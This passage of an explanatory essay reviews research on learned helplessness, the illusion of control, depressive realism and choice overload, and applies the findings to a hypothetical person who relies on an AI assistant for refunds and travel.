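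## What happens to people and animals when control is taken away or given to them?

Surveys leave it unclear whether losing control changes people or people who are already changing lose control. Experimenters can settle this by deciding who gets control. But someone who can stop an unpleasant event usually also experiences less of it, so a good experiment has to separate the benefit of control from the benefit of shorter exposure.

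### Shocks with and without control

In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) tested the effects of control over electric shocks on three groups of eight dogs. The first group received 64 shocks while strapped in a harness, and a dog could end each shock by pressing a panel with its head. The second group, the yoked group, received 64 shocks of the same strength, each lasting as long as the first group's average for that shock, but pressing the same panels did nothing. The third group received no shocks in the harness.

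The first two groups therefore received the same amount of shock on average and differed only in contingency. Pressing the panel made a shock more likely to end for the first group (ΔP above zero) but not for the yoked group (ΔP = 0). The third group of dogs received no shocks and served as a baseline.

A day later, each dog went into a box divided by a shoulder-high barrier. On each of ten trials, some of the lights went out, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. Any dog could now avoid or end the shock by jumping over the barrier.

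| Group | Average failures in 10 trials | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|
| Could stop the earlier shocks | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked, could not stop them | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No earlier shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The researchers retested the six most passive yoked dogs a week later, and five still failed on every trial. The groups were small, and the researchers had excluded two dogs from the first group for not learning to use the panel. This may have removed slow learners from that group alone, though one of the two escaped normally when later tested in the box.

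Seligman and Maier called the effect learned helplessness. They argued that the yoked dogs had learned they could not end a shock and expected the same in the box, so they had little reason to try. The expectation also seemed to stop them learning from success. Some jumped the barrier and ended the shock, then went back to enduring it on the next trial. Like the tenant who thinks letters are useless, they had control but did not use it. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* (1968), Seligman, Maier and Geer reduced the problem by repeatedly forcing helpless dogs to make the movement that ended the shock.

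The effect of inescapable shock also depends on how hard the later task is. In *Learned helplessness in the rat* (1975), rats that had received inescapable shock were worse at escaping later shock when escape took three bar presses, but not when it took fewer, so an easy test could miss the effect.

### Students and loud noise

*Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness* (Hiroto, 1974) adapted the experiment for 96 students, using a 110-decibel tone instead of shocks. One group could stop the tone by pressing a button, a second group had a button that did nothing, and a third skipped this stage. All three groups then tried a different device, which stopped the tone when they slid a knob to the correct side. Students whose button had done nothing failed on more than half of the 18 trials, compared with 13% for those whose button had worked and 11% for those who had skipped the first stage.

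In Hiroto's experiment, students with the useless button heard five seconds of noise on every trial, while the others heard an average of 1.4 seconds. Both groups rated the tone's unpleasantness at about 3.6 out of 7, which suggests that the extra noise was not the cause but doesn't rule it out.

The experiment also varied whether students believed they had control. Before the second stage, half were told that stopping the tone depended on skill and half that it was a guessing game, although the knob worked the same way for everyone. A warning light came on before each tone, and students could prevent the tone by moving the knob in time. Those told that it depended on skill did so on 6.1 trials on average, compared with 3.2 for those told that it was a guessing game. Believing they had control therefore helped people use it, probably because it gave them a reason to look for the pattern.

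Hiroto suggested that the useless button and the instructions about chance both worked by making people expect that acting makes no difference. Both slowed people down. But the button increased outright failures without reducing the number of tones people prevented, while the instructions reduced the number prevented without increasing outright failures, so a single expectation may not explain both effects.

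Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that helplessness could carry over between quite different tasks. People who had been unable to stop a noise later did worse at anagrams, and people who had worked on unsolvable problems later failed to stop a noise.

The theory based on dogs could not explain why some people generalise in this way and others don't. In Hiroto's experiment, a recording told even the students with the useless button that there was something they could do to stop the tone. A student who believed it might conclude that she was failing at something others could do, while another might suspect that the button was broken. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned helplessness in humans*, revised the theory to take account of such explanations, which they classified in three ways:

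- **Internal or external:** whether the cause lies in the person or elsewhere. Internal explanations of failure lower self-esteem.
- **Stable or unstable:** whether the cause will last. Stable explanations make helplessness last longer.
- **Global or specific:** whether the cause affects many areas of life or one. Global explanations make helplessness spread.

An insurer refuses Helen a refund. If she thinks "I'm hopeless at everything practical", the theory predicts that she will also give up on her bank and her travel plans. If she thinks "that clerk was in a bad mood", she will probably call again tomorrow. According to the theory, people who habitually explain bad events in the first way are more prone to depression, though other psychologists have proposed that depressed people see their lack of control accurately.

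### Passivity as the default

In 2016 Maier and Seligman concluded that their original theory "got it backward". They now held that passivity is an unlearned response to prolonged unpleasant events, and that animals instead learn that they have control. The dog experiment could not have distinguished the two theories, because both predict that only the yoked dogs will fail. In the original theory, lack of control causes the damage, whereas in the revised one the shocks cause it and control prevents it.

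The evidence for the change came from studies of rats' brains, which Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) review in *From helplessness to controllability*. Shock activates the dorsal raphe nucleus, a group of brainstem cells that release serotonin in other parts of the brain, where it increases fear and inhibits escape. If the rat can stop the shock, its medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, detects this and inhibits the raphe cells. If the rat has no control, the raphe cells become oversensitive for a few days. This would explain why helplessness in rats usually fades after two or three days, which would be surprising if they had learned a lasting lesson.

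Two experiments separated having control from the brain's response to it. In the first, rats could stop shocks by turning a wheel, but the researchers had silenced the prefrontal area. The rats still turned the wheel normally, but later they were as passive as rats that had had no control. In the second, the researchers activated the same area in rats whose wheel did nothing, and those rats later escaped well. The protection therefore depended on brain activity that normally accompanies control. Nobody knows whether this activity resembles a human belief.

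How an animal learns to control the shock also matters. Control protects male rats only if they learn to turn the wheel using a goal-directed system, which tracks what an action achieves, rather than habit. Female rats learned the task equally well but relied on habit, and control did not protect them. When the researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the females' prefrontal cortex, the females switched to the goal-directed system and gained the protection. Until recently, almost all of this research used males.

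The revised theory still has critics. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a commentary on the 2016 paper, argues that the evidence does not yet rule out the original theory. Baratta and colleagues themselves note that researchers are unsure which part of the human brain corresponds to the relevant area in rats.

The two theories suggest different dangers for someone with an AI assistant. Under the original theory, Helen would become helpless by repeatedly finding that her efforts changed nothing. She wouldn't learn this from an assistant that does everything for her, because she wouldn't be making the efforts. Under the revised theory, the assistant could still deprive her of the experience of dealing with something unpleasant herself, which would protect her. Baratta and colleagues speculate that people who experience only good events may never develop this protection.

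### The unused button

People often have control that they never use. In experiments by the psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer, people worked on tasks while loud bursts of noise played. The experimenters told some of them that pressing a button would stop the noise, but asked them to press it only if they had to, and hardly anyone did.

Noise harmed people mostly after it stopped, when they became frustrated more easily, gave up sooner and did worse on tasks (Klein, Faraday and Quigley, 2004, *Gender Differences in Biobehavioral Aftereffects of Stress*). These effects were smaller in people who believed they could have stopped the noise.

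The benefit must have come from people's belief that they could stop the noise. Those who never pressed the button heard the same noise as people without one, and a disconnected button would have felt the same to them. The belief may have helped because people with a button expected to be able to stop the noise before it became unbearable. Predictable noise also had milder aftereffects, so part of the benefit may come from reduced uncertainty rather than from control itself.

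The formal measures of empowerment differ in whether they count a button that nobody presses. Channel capacity counts it if it works, and subjective empowerment counts it if the person believes it works. Effective empowerment does not count it. An assistant trained to maximise effective empowerment would therefore have no reason to keep a stop button that its user never presses, although removing it could make the user's life more stressful.

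The experiments don't show that a fake button would be enough in everyday life. They were short, and the experimenters discouraged people from testing the button. Over months of using an assistant, Helen would probably try to stop it at some point. If nothing happened, she would be in the same position as Hiroto's students with the useless button.

### Choices in a nursing home

In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tested whether more control would help people in everyday life. They chose two floors with similar residents in a Connecticut nursing home and randomly assigned each a treatment. On one floor, the administrator gave a talk stressing the residents' responsibility for themselves, and the residents could make more choices and each received a plant to look after. On the other floor, the talk stressed the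 staff's responsibility for the residents, and the staff made the decisions and looked after the plants.

Residents on the first floor became more alert and active, and reported greater well-being, than those on the second. Eighteen months later, 7 of 47 residents from the first floor had died, compared with 13 of 44 from the second.

The study is famous, but its evidence is weak. If the treatment had no effect, a difference in deaths at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Even that estimate assumes that the residents were independent of one another, but those on each floor shared nurses, neighbours and routines, so the experiment in effect compared two floors. The World Database of Happiness, a catalogue of research on well-being, lists *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* as having data on 45 people and a non-response rate of 51%.

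The study also had no untreated floor for comparison, so the second talk could have caused some of the difference by discouraging residents. Because the first floor received a talk, real choices and a plant together, the study can't show whether actual control, belief in control or having something to care for made the difference.

### Gaining control and then losing it

Earlier experience of control can protect animals from the effects of losing it. In a second experiment, Seligman and Maier first let nine dogs escape shocks in the box, then gave them inescapable shocks in the harness. Back in the box, the dogs escaped about as well as dogs that had received no shocks in the harness. While in the harness, they had also pressed the useless panels more than dogs without the earlier experience. Baratta and colleagues report that rats that had controlled shocks in adolescence were still protected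 from the effects of uncontrollable shocks 56 days later, as adults.

Richard Schulz and Barbara Hanusa reported a less encouraging result in people. In an earlier experiment, Schulz had divided 40 retirement home residents into four groups of ten and arranged for students to visit three of the groups over about two months. One group chose when visits took place and how long they lasted, another was told in advance when visitors would come, and the third received unannounced visits. By the end, the first two groups were healthier and more active than the third group and the group with no visits.

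Schulz and Hanusa (1978) checked on the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the experiment ended and found that the benefits had gone. Health and zest for life had declined in the two groups that gained most, while the other two had stayed about the same. Zest was rated from 1 ("completely hopeless") to 9 ("extremely enthusiastic about life"), according to the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Schulz & Hartman-Hanusa (1978)*.

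The residents who had received unannounced visits also lost company but did not decline in the same way, so losing company can't be the whole explanation. However, the groups were very small, and the residents who had only known when visitors would come fared much like those who had chosen the times. The harm may therefore have come from losing something predictable to look forward to, rather than from losing control.

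Animals can also react badly when they lack control, even if having had it helps them later. In *The effects of control over high intensity noise on plasma cortisol levels*, Hanson, Larson and Snowdon (1976) compared monkeys that could control a loud noise, had lost control of it, had never had control, or heard no noise. Cortisol, a stress hormone, was normal in monkeys with control but raised in those that had lost it or never had it. Monkeys that had lost control became more aggressive, while those that had never had it spent less time in contact with others. The hormone result may not apply to other species, because Baratta and colleagues report that shock raises rats' stress hormones equally with or without control.

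The dogs in the second experiment were tested where they could escape again, so it helped to keep trying. The retirement home residents had no way to bring the visits back. The nursing home residents had heard that they were responsible for their own lives, a message that could still make sense after the researchers left. In the 1978 theory's terms, they had a more internal and stable explanation for their control than people whose control depended on a visitor.

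Helen's control over her refunds and travel also depends on an assistant that others can withdraw. If the company closes the service or raises the price beyond what she can afford, she could be more distressed than a neighbour who never had an assistant, even if both can write a letter equally well. She may also have less practice at persisting alone, since people can give up sooner on problems after AI help ends. She would be better prepared if she had sometimes handled a difficult claim herself while the assistant was still available to help.

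## How accurately do people judge their control, and does it help to overestimate it?

People need a roughly correct idea of how much control they have in order to use it or prepare for losing it. Questionnaires about life in general can't test how accurate people's ideas are, because nobody knows how much control the respondents actually have. In the laboratory, psychologists can set how much control people have, ask them to estimate it, and compare the two.

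### Langer's lotteries

The best-known claim in this field is that people see control where there is only chance. Ellen Langer, who also ran the nursing home experiment, named this the illusion of control in 1975. In one of her studies, 53 office workers bought lottery tickets for $1 each, and the money collected was the prize. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer’s Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, report that 27 workers chose their own ticket and the experimenter gave tickets to the other 26. When Langer later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. With one winner among 53 tickets, each ticket was worth about $1.

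In another study, people learned the three numbers on their lottery ticket either over several days or all at once. They could then swap it for a ticket in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned the numbers gradually, 64% kept their ticket, compared with 32% of the others. Langer concluded that choice, involvement, competition and familiarity make people treat games of chance like games of skill.

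But the price people ask for a ticket doesn't directly measure how likely they think it is to win. The tickets in the first study had pictures of football players on them, and Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) suggest that people may have asked for more because they had picked a player they liked. They may also have dreaded selling a ticket they had picked and then seeing it win. The effect has also been hard to reproduce. A 1995 article by Kühberger and colleagues, discussed in the blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), reports four failed attempts to replicate it.

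Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In the first nine, people either chose or received lottery numbers, roulette colours or identical-looking chocolates. Those who chose were no more confident of winning, bet no more money and expected no more pleasure from their chocolate. The measures did respond to real control. When the numbers in a lottery had different chances of winning, from 10% to 60%, people who could choose bet an average of $0.25, compared with $0.20 for those who couldn't. When every number had a 35% chance, both groups bet $0.18.

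In some later experiments, one of several identical boxes held a prize, and people who chose their box did seem overconfident. With three boxes, they put their box's chance of winning at 35.6% on average, compared with 32.1% among people who received a box at random. But such a gap can appear even if choosing doesn't change anyone's estimates. Suppose 30 people out of 100 have a hunch that the middle box has a 50% chance, and the other 70 think the boxes are equal. If everyone chooses, all 30 take the middle box, and the average estimate for people's own boxes is about 38%. If the experimenter hands out boxes at random, only about 10 of the 30 get the middle box, and the average is about 33%.

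Klusowski and colleagues therefore asked some people for estimates before they had a box. Although these people had been told that the boxes had equal chances, 33% in one experiment and 26% in another gave unequal estimates. Choosing a box did not raise people's estimate for the box they thought most likely to win. In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (2024), Monson, James and colleagues repeated the test with 3,064 people. Of those who chose a box, 22.0% gave unequal estimates, compared with 22.2% of those who received one and 20.7% of those who answered beforehand. Unequal estimates were more common among superstitious people and those with more severe gambling problems.

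Many people therefore hold false beliefs about chance, but giving them a choice doesn't seem to cause those beliefs. Clark and Wohl reply that real lottery players often choose birthdays or other numbers they already consider special, so belief guides their choices too. The experiments also didn't test the other three influences that Langer described, such as involvement, which slot machine makers use. Some machines have a button for stopping the reels, although the result is fixed when the reels start to spin. Players who win after pressing it can feel strongly that they caused the win.

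People also notice whether a choice matters. In an experiment that Cramer and Perreault describe, an envelope determined how long each person would spend on dull proofreading. People who picked between envelopes with different times felt more in control than people who picked between envelopes with the same time, even before they learned the result. Picking between envelopes with the same time made people feel no more in control than letting a coin decide.

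### The button and the light

In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published the most influential test of how well people estimate their control. On each trial, students decided whether to press a button, and then a green light either came on or did not. Alloy and Abramson set the contingency (the difference that pressing made to the chance of the light) between zero and 75 percentage points. Afterwards, the students estimated how much control they had.

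When students who weren't depressed had no control over whether a light came on, they overestimated their control if it came on often or if they wanted it to. When they did have control but didn't want the light to come on, they underestimated their control.

Later studies confirmed that frequent success raises estimates of control. According to *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning*, people's judgements respond to small changes in contingency. But when pressing makes no difference, people still report at least moderate control if the light comes on 75% of the time, and close to none if it rarely comes on.

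Someone who presses on nearly every trial rarely sees what happens when she doesn't, so, like the customer who always appeals to her insurer, she can't tell that her successes don't depend on pressing. Clark and Wohl report that instructions to think analytically reduce the illusion of control.

An AI assistant that usually succeeds could mislead Helen in the same way. If she always gives it detailed instructions for her trips and the trips go well, she may credit the instructions. To check, she would have to leave them out for a few trips and compare the results.

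When people can't make such a comparison, they may believe what they are told. In a virtual reality experiment by Hobbs and colleagues (2010), some students rode an elevator after being falsely told that they could control it. They felt as much in control as students who could control it.

### Are depressed people more accurate?

In Alloy and Abramson's experiments, depressed students judged their control accurately, even when they had none, although the theory of learned helplessness predicted that depressed people would underestimate their control. Psychologists call this depressive realism, and it became popular as the idea that depressed people are "sadder but wiser".

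The result depended on details of the task. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* describes a 2005 study by Msetfi and colleagues, who varied the pause between trials. Non-depressed people overestimated their control only when the pauses were long and the light came on often.

The pauses may matter because people treat them as evidence. Suppose the light comes on after 15 of 20 presses, and on 15 of the 20 trials when the person doesn't press. The contingency is zero. But if the person also counts 40 moments of waiting, when there was no press and no light, the light came on in only 15 of 60 cases without a press:

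Without the pauses: 15/20 − 15/20 = 0

With the pauses: 15/20 − 15/60 = 0.50

If the light comes on in only 5 of 20 trials of each kind, counting the pauses raises the contingency to just 0.17, which would explain why the illusion occurs only when the light comes on often. On this account, non-depressed people judged correctly from everything they had seen, while depressed people ignored part of it. Counting the pauses is debatable because nobody could press the button during them, but in everyday life nothing marks where one trial ends and the next begins.

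Another possible explanation, which *Illusions of causality* proposes and *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* also examines, is that depressed people are more passive. Someone who presses on 36 of 40 trials has only four trials on which to learn what happens when she doesn't press, while someone who presses on 20 has a much better comparison, whatever her mood. How people respond also matters. In *Accounting for depressive realism in contingency judgments*, the effect appeared only when students had to choose between "pressing" and "not pressing" options.

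Most of this research used mildly depressed students, and studies of patients have supported the theory less. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* found that depressed patients were consistently more negative about their control than other people. When they seemed more accurate, this was largely because they applied the wrong rule to poorer information. A dissertation by Cobbs found that clinically depressed people were no more accurate than others, and that both groups apparently based their estimates on how often they succeeded. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, patients had more symptoms of depression than the comparison group, but frequent success misled both groups equally.

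A 2012 meta-analysis by Moore and Fresco found an average effect of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev and colleagues, 2022), a preregistered replication with 246 online workers and 134 students, found no evidence that symptoms of depression were related to the illusion of control. According to the university's account in Neuroscience News, *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, online workers with more symptoms overestimated their control, while symptoms made little difference among students.

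Alloy disputed the replication. According to Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, she objected that it repeated only the second of the four original experiments, which had the least robust results. She also pointed out that its non-depressed participants had not shown the usual illusion of control, and without that illusion, depressed people can't be more realistic than others. But she agreed that the popular version of the theory is wrong, and said that depressive realism occurs only under certain conditions.

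Even a reliable effect would not show that depressed people judge control better. Someone who always says they have no control is exactly right when they have none but badly wrong when they have a lot, so a fair test has to include both situations.

### Why people can err in both directions

Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) argued that research on the illusion of control had concentrated on situations where people have little or no control. A person with no control can't underestimate it, so any error has to be an overestimate. Gino and colleagues also studied situations where people had a lot of control, and found that people underestimated it. Cobbs had found the same pattern.

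Both errors can arise from sensible guessing. A person who has seen only a little evidence should not rely on it completely, because some of it reflects luck. She does better to combine it with what she expected beforehand:

Estimate = w × control observed + (1 − w) × control expected

Here w is the weight she gives to the evidence, from 0 to 1. Suppose she expects 50% control in an unfamiliar situation, and the evidence is right on average.

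| Actual control | Estimate from little evidence (w = 0.4) | Estimate from much evidence (w = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 5% |
| 25% | 40% | 27.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 60% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 70% | 95% |

With little evidence, she overestimates low control by up to 30 points and underestimates high control by as much. These errors don't come from self-flattery or modesty, and both shrink as she gets more evidence.

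The same formula can produce apparent depressive realism. Suppose a pessimist expects only 10% control and gives the evidence the same weight of 0.4. With no actual control, the pessimist estimates 6% and seems much more realistic than the person in the table, who estimates 30%. With 75% control, the other person's estimate of 60% is closer than the pessimist's 36%. The two use the evidence equally well, and the pessimist is more accurate only when actual control is low.

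People may also find it easier to tell whether they have any control than to tell how much. Cramer and Perreault describe an experiment in which people positioned 24 cards, and the position mattered for none, a quarter, half or three quarters of them. People in the group where it never mattered felt less in control than everyone else. The other three groups didn't differ significantly in how much control they felt, although one had three times as much control as another.

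If people underestimate their control when they have a lot of it, the typical mistake in everyday life may be underestimating control rather than overestimating it as gamblers do, because much of what people do at home and at work has a large and reliable effect. For example, a tenant loses money if he could stop a wrongful charge with one letter but assumes that writing wouldn't work. An experiment in which nothing participants do has any effect can't detect this kind of mistake.

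### Do positive illusions support mental health?

Depressive realism seemed important partly because it implied that mentally healthy people are mistaken about themselves. In 1988, Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued more generally that most healthy people have an inflated view of themselves, exaggerate their control and are unrealistically optimistic about the future. They called these beliefs positive illusions and claimed that they help people be happy, care about others and persist with difficult work.

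Colvin and Block (1994) objected that many of the studies behind the theory had no independent measure of the truth. If most people rate themselves above average, some must be wrong, but others really are above average, and the ratings don't show whether the mistaken people are the healthy ones. Colvin and Block also objected to drawing conclusions about mental health from mildly unhappy students doing artificial tasks. The later failures to find depressive realism strengthen this second objection.

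The theory still has some support. A 2018 meta-analysis by Dufner and colleagues found that people who see themselves more favourably tend to be better adjusted, by other people's ratings as well as their own. Favourable self-views also predicted later adjustment. But this research covers people's general opinion of themselves, so it doesn't show that exaggerating one's control is healthy. Robins and Beer (2001) found that students who overrated themselves had some short-term benefits but did not get better grades and were no more likely to graduate.

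The clearest evidence that an illusion of control can help comes from an experiment with people who have panic disorder, for whom breathing air rich in carbon dioxide can cause intense anxiety. Clark and Wohl report that patients had significantly less anxiety and fewer symptoms of panic if they had a dial that supposedly reduced the carbon dioxide. The dial did nothing, so the relief must have come from believing that it worked. However, the experiment was short and run by other people, and the belief didn't distract the patients from anything more useful.

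Evidence that overconfidence helps people learn is weaker than it looks. Earlier studies found that very overconfident children's performance on a memory task held up better than that of less confident children. *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children’s Learning?* replicated this result with 30 children aged six to eight, but traced it to how researchers select the children. A child who predicts eight correct answers and gets only four counts as very overconfident. If the four was partly bad luck, the child will probably do better next time, whatever she believes, just as a child who had a lucky first round will probably do worse.

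### The traders

In 2003, Mark Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues published a study of the illusion of control among traders at investment banks in the City of London. A trader's job involves judging how much they can influence or predict. Each trader watched a line move across a screen like a share price and tried to raise it with three keys. They were told that the line moved partly at random and that the keys might have some effect. The keys had no effect, so the traders' ratings of their own success measured how prone they were to the illusion.

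Traders with stronger illusions of control scored worse on analysis, risk management and contribution to profits, and earned less. Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues argue that the illusion makes people ignore feedback, learn less and take bigger risks than they realise. A trader who credits her skill for a lucky month may bet more the next month and, if she loses, see no reason to study what went wrong.

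The study can't show that the illusion caused the poor results, since poor analysis might make a trader both earn less and misjudge what the keys did. Because the keys never worked, we also can't tell whether the traders who did well were good at judging control or simply sceptical. But the results are evidence against the idea that overestimating control generally helps people succeed, at least in a job where luck and skill are hard to tell apart.

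Clark and Wohl report a strong association between illusions of control and disordered gambling, in which people keep betting despite the harm. In one study, people with gambling problems also overestimated how well a fictional medicine worked, so their mistakes about cause and effect may extend beyond gambling.

### When overestimation pays and when it costs

The effect of overestimating control depends on what it makes a person do. Suppose Helen's insurer has refused her a $200 refund. Each letter of appeal costs her $5 in time and postage and has a 10% chance of success, however many have failed before. One letter is therefore worth writing:

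0.10 × $200 − $5 = $15

If Helen thinks the chance is 30%, she will still write, and she loses nothing by being wrong. If she thinks it is 2%, she will expect a letter to bring in only $4 on average, so she won't write and will give up an expected $15. When trying costs little and the prize is large, overestimating the chance of success is safer than underestimating it.

Overestimation can also make her persist. Suppose that with an accurate estimate Helen would be discouraged by the first refusal and stop, but that with her 30% estimate she would send up to three letters. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. She would send 2.71 letters on average, because she stops once she has won:

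0.271 × $200 − 2.71 × $5 = $40.65

Her overestimate is worth about $26 more than sending a single letter because it keeps her writing. An accurate estimate would also justify continuing, since each new letter is still worth $15. Overestimation helps only because it offsets her tendency to get discouraged. It could also help directly if confidence made her letters more persuasive.

Now suppose the insurer ignores all appeals, but Helen could complain to an ombudsman, an independent official who settles disputes. A complaint would cost her $20 in time and have a 50% chance of getting the refund, so it is worth $80 on average. If Helen wrongly thinks each letter to the insurer has a 50% chance, a letter seems worth $95, and she writes to the insurer instead. She sends four letters and misses the ombudsman's deadline. She has lost $20 instead of gaining an expected $80, so overestimating her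 control has cost her $100.

Confidence helps when the only alternative is to give up, but the same confidence can do harm when there is something better to try. In a 1997 study using imagined business decisions, Whyte and colleagues raised some people's confidence and found that they were more likely to stick with a failing plan. Albert Bandura, who developed the idea of self-efficacy, thought moderate optimism about one's abilities could be an advantage, but he recommended a highly accurate view of them where the margin for error is small and mistakes have serious consequences. A swimmer who slightly overestimates how far she can swim may train harder, but she shouldn't rely on that estimate to cross a strait alone.

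People may be able to get some of the benefits of both accuracy and optimism. Peter Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney (1989) found that people had weaker illusions of control while weighing a decision than while planning how to carry one out. Helen needs an accurate estimate when she chooses between the insurer, the ombudsman and her assistant. Once she is writing, some optimism will do little harm, as long as she has decided beforehand how many refusals she will accept before trying something else.

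## Do more options make people feel more in control?

An AI assistant can easily give a person more options. If Helen wants a weekend away, her assistant can find 200 hotels in the time it used to take her to look up one. Formal measures of empowerment would generally count this as a gain in control. Whether people feel better off seems to depend less on how many options they have than on how hard those options are to compare.

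### The value of choosing

*Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* reports that people, rats, pigeons and monkeys prefer to have a choice. In a typical experiment, participants decide between a stage where they can pick one of two actions and a stage with one compulsory action. According to *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control*, the preference persists even when choosing takes more effort and brings no better outcome. Lauren Leotti, Sheena Iyengar and Kevin Ochsner argued in 2010 that the need for control is biological and that people satisfy it by making choices. But participants may also prefer choice because they are curious or want to explore the options and use what they learn later.

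Choice also increases people's intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. In *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes*, Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008) combined the results of 41 North American studies in a meta-analysis. In one of the studies, people who had picked three of six puzzles later spent more free time on puzzles than people whose puzzles the experimenter had picked.

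On average, choice raised motivation by 0.30 standard deviations, or by about 0.2 after correcting for unfavourable results that probably went unpublished. It raised people's sense of competence, which is closer to felt control, by 0.59 standard deviations, although that figure comes from only eight groups of participants. Choice had no clear effect on how much people learned.

The benefit was largest when people made two to four choices in a row (0.61), compared with one choice (0.21) or five or more (0.32). The drop after four choices is uncertain because it was not significant in an analysis that allowed for real differences between studies. Three to five options per choice seemed best, but that pattern could easily be due to chance.

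Choices that didn't affect the task itself raised motivation the most. In one study, people in an aerobics class rated 12 pieces of music and were told that the class would use their preferences. Another group exercised to the same music without rating it. The first group enjoyed the class more and felt more competent, each by almost a standard deviation, although they had influenced only the background music. The study had only 34 participants, but it suggests that designers could make users feel more capable by letting them decide things that hardly matter.

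But people also respond to how much a choice achieves. *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice* reports four experiments in which motivation generally increased with the amount of control a choice gave. Participants also preferred tasks that took less effort, and did better at them.

### Six jams or twenty-four

The best-known evidence that choice can backfire comes from a 2000 study by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, described in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010). They set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store, sometimes with 6 jams and sometimes with 24, and everyone who stopped got a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. More shoppers stopped when there were 24 jams, but only 3% of them bought a jam with the coupon, compared with 30% of those who had seen 6.

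Iyengar and Lepper also had people pick a chocolate from a selection of 6 or 30. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder and more frustrating. They were also less satisfied with their pick, rating it 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for those who chose from 6.

Psychologists call this effect choice overload, and it has proved unreliable. When Scheibehenne repeated the jam study with 504 people in a German supermarket, the size of the selection made no difference. Scheibehenne and colleagues then combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants, in which the large selections averaged 34 options and the small ones seven. The average effect was almost zero, at 0.02 standard deviations (margin of error −0.09 to 0.12), where a positive number means more options made things worse. Published studies found more overload than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals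 favoured the surprising result.

An average effect near zero can include opposite effects in different groups of people. In a 2003 experiment by Alexander Chernev, people picked from 4 or 16 chocolates. Those who already had an ideal chocolate in mind held to their choice more firmly when they picked from 16 rather than 4 (by 0.36 standard deviations), while those without an ideal in mind held to it less firmly (by 0.72).

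### When many options become too many

Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, used earlier research to identify four conditions under which more options lead to choice overload. They found significant overload overall once they took these conditions into account.

Overload is more likely when people are unsure what they want, as in the chocolate experiment. Someone who wants a quiet hotel near the station can quickly rule out most of 200 hotels, but someone with no preferences has to consider them all. *Choice overload*, an entry on a behavioural economics website, mentions conflicting research suggesting that sellers should offer more choice where people feel ignorant, as with wine, and less where they feel knowledgeable, as with soft drinks.

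Options can also be hard to rank when each is better in a different way. If one hotel is cheap, another quiet and a third close to the station, Helen has to give something up whichever she picks. She can choose easily among any number of hotels if one is both cheaper and better than the rest.

How hard it is to choose also depends on how much people have to read and how long they have. In one experiment, people were less satisfied after choosing from 30 pencils than from 6 (by 0.81 standard deviations) when the descriptions covered six features, but not when they covered one. In another, a larger selection of chocolates reduced satisfaction only under time pressure, though each condition had just 21 people. Sorting the options into categories can help. In one study, a larger selection lowered satisfaction only when there were no categories.

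The fourth condition is the person's goal. Someone who enjoys planning trips may happily spend an evening looking at 200 hotels, while someone who mainly wants to save effort is more likely to give up or regret a hasty choice.

The two meta-analyses conflict less than their headline results suggest. Each average depends on how many of its experiments created the conditions for overload, which researchers often did deliberately, for example by using exotic products or removing familiar ones. So neither average shows how often overload happens in everyday life. Scheibehenne and colleagues point out that people can avoid overload with simple rules, such as taking the first option that is good enough.

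Most of this research measured purchases, satisfaction or regret, so it is only indirect evidence about felt control. For example, a shopper who looks at 24 jams and buys none may feel entirely in control of that decision.

### Control that people would rather not have

Sometimes people don't want control even when the choice is simple. In a 1989 review, the psychologist Jerry Burger argued that people may react badly to gaining control if it makes them worry about how they look to others, makes a good outcome less likely, or makes an unpleasant event more predictable, so that they dwell on it.

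Suppose Helen is going away for the weekend with five friends, who ask her to pick the hotel. She gains control over the trip, but she will also take the blame if the hotel is bad. If one of the friends travels for work and knows the city, Helen may reasonably expect that friend to pick a better one. Letting the friend decide would give her less control over where they stay but a better chance of a good weekend.

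Having to justify a decision can also contribute to choice overload. Scheibehenne and colleagues found that a large selection put people off choosing when they knew they would have to justify their choice. The researchers suggest this is because the best options in a large selection tend to be similar, which makes it harder to give a reason for picking one.

### What an extra option changes

An extra option can affect what a person is able to bring about, how well they choose, and how much in control they feel. Channel capacity measures only the first. It rises by one bit each time the number of reachable outcomes doubles, no matter how long the outcomes take to compare. A shopper at the jam table could reach 7 outcomes with 6 jams (2.81 bits) and 25 with 24 jams (4.64 bits), counting "buy nothing" as an outcome.

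Effective empowerment, which is based on what people actually do, can rank the tables the other way round. Suppose one shopper visits many times, buys as often as the people in the study did, and picks each jam equally often. Her influence over what she takes home has two parts, one for whether she buys and one for which jam she buys:

Six jams: 0.881 + 0.30 × 2.585 = 1.66 bits

24 jams: 0.194 + 0.03 × 4.585 = 0.33 bits

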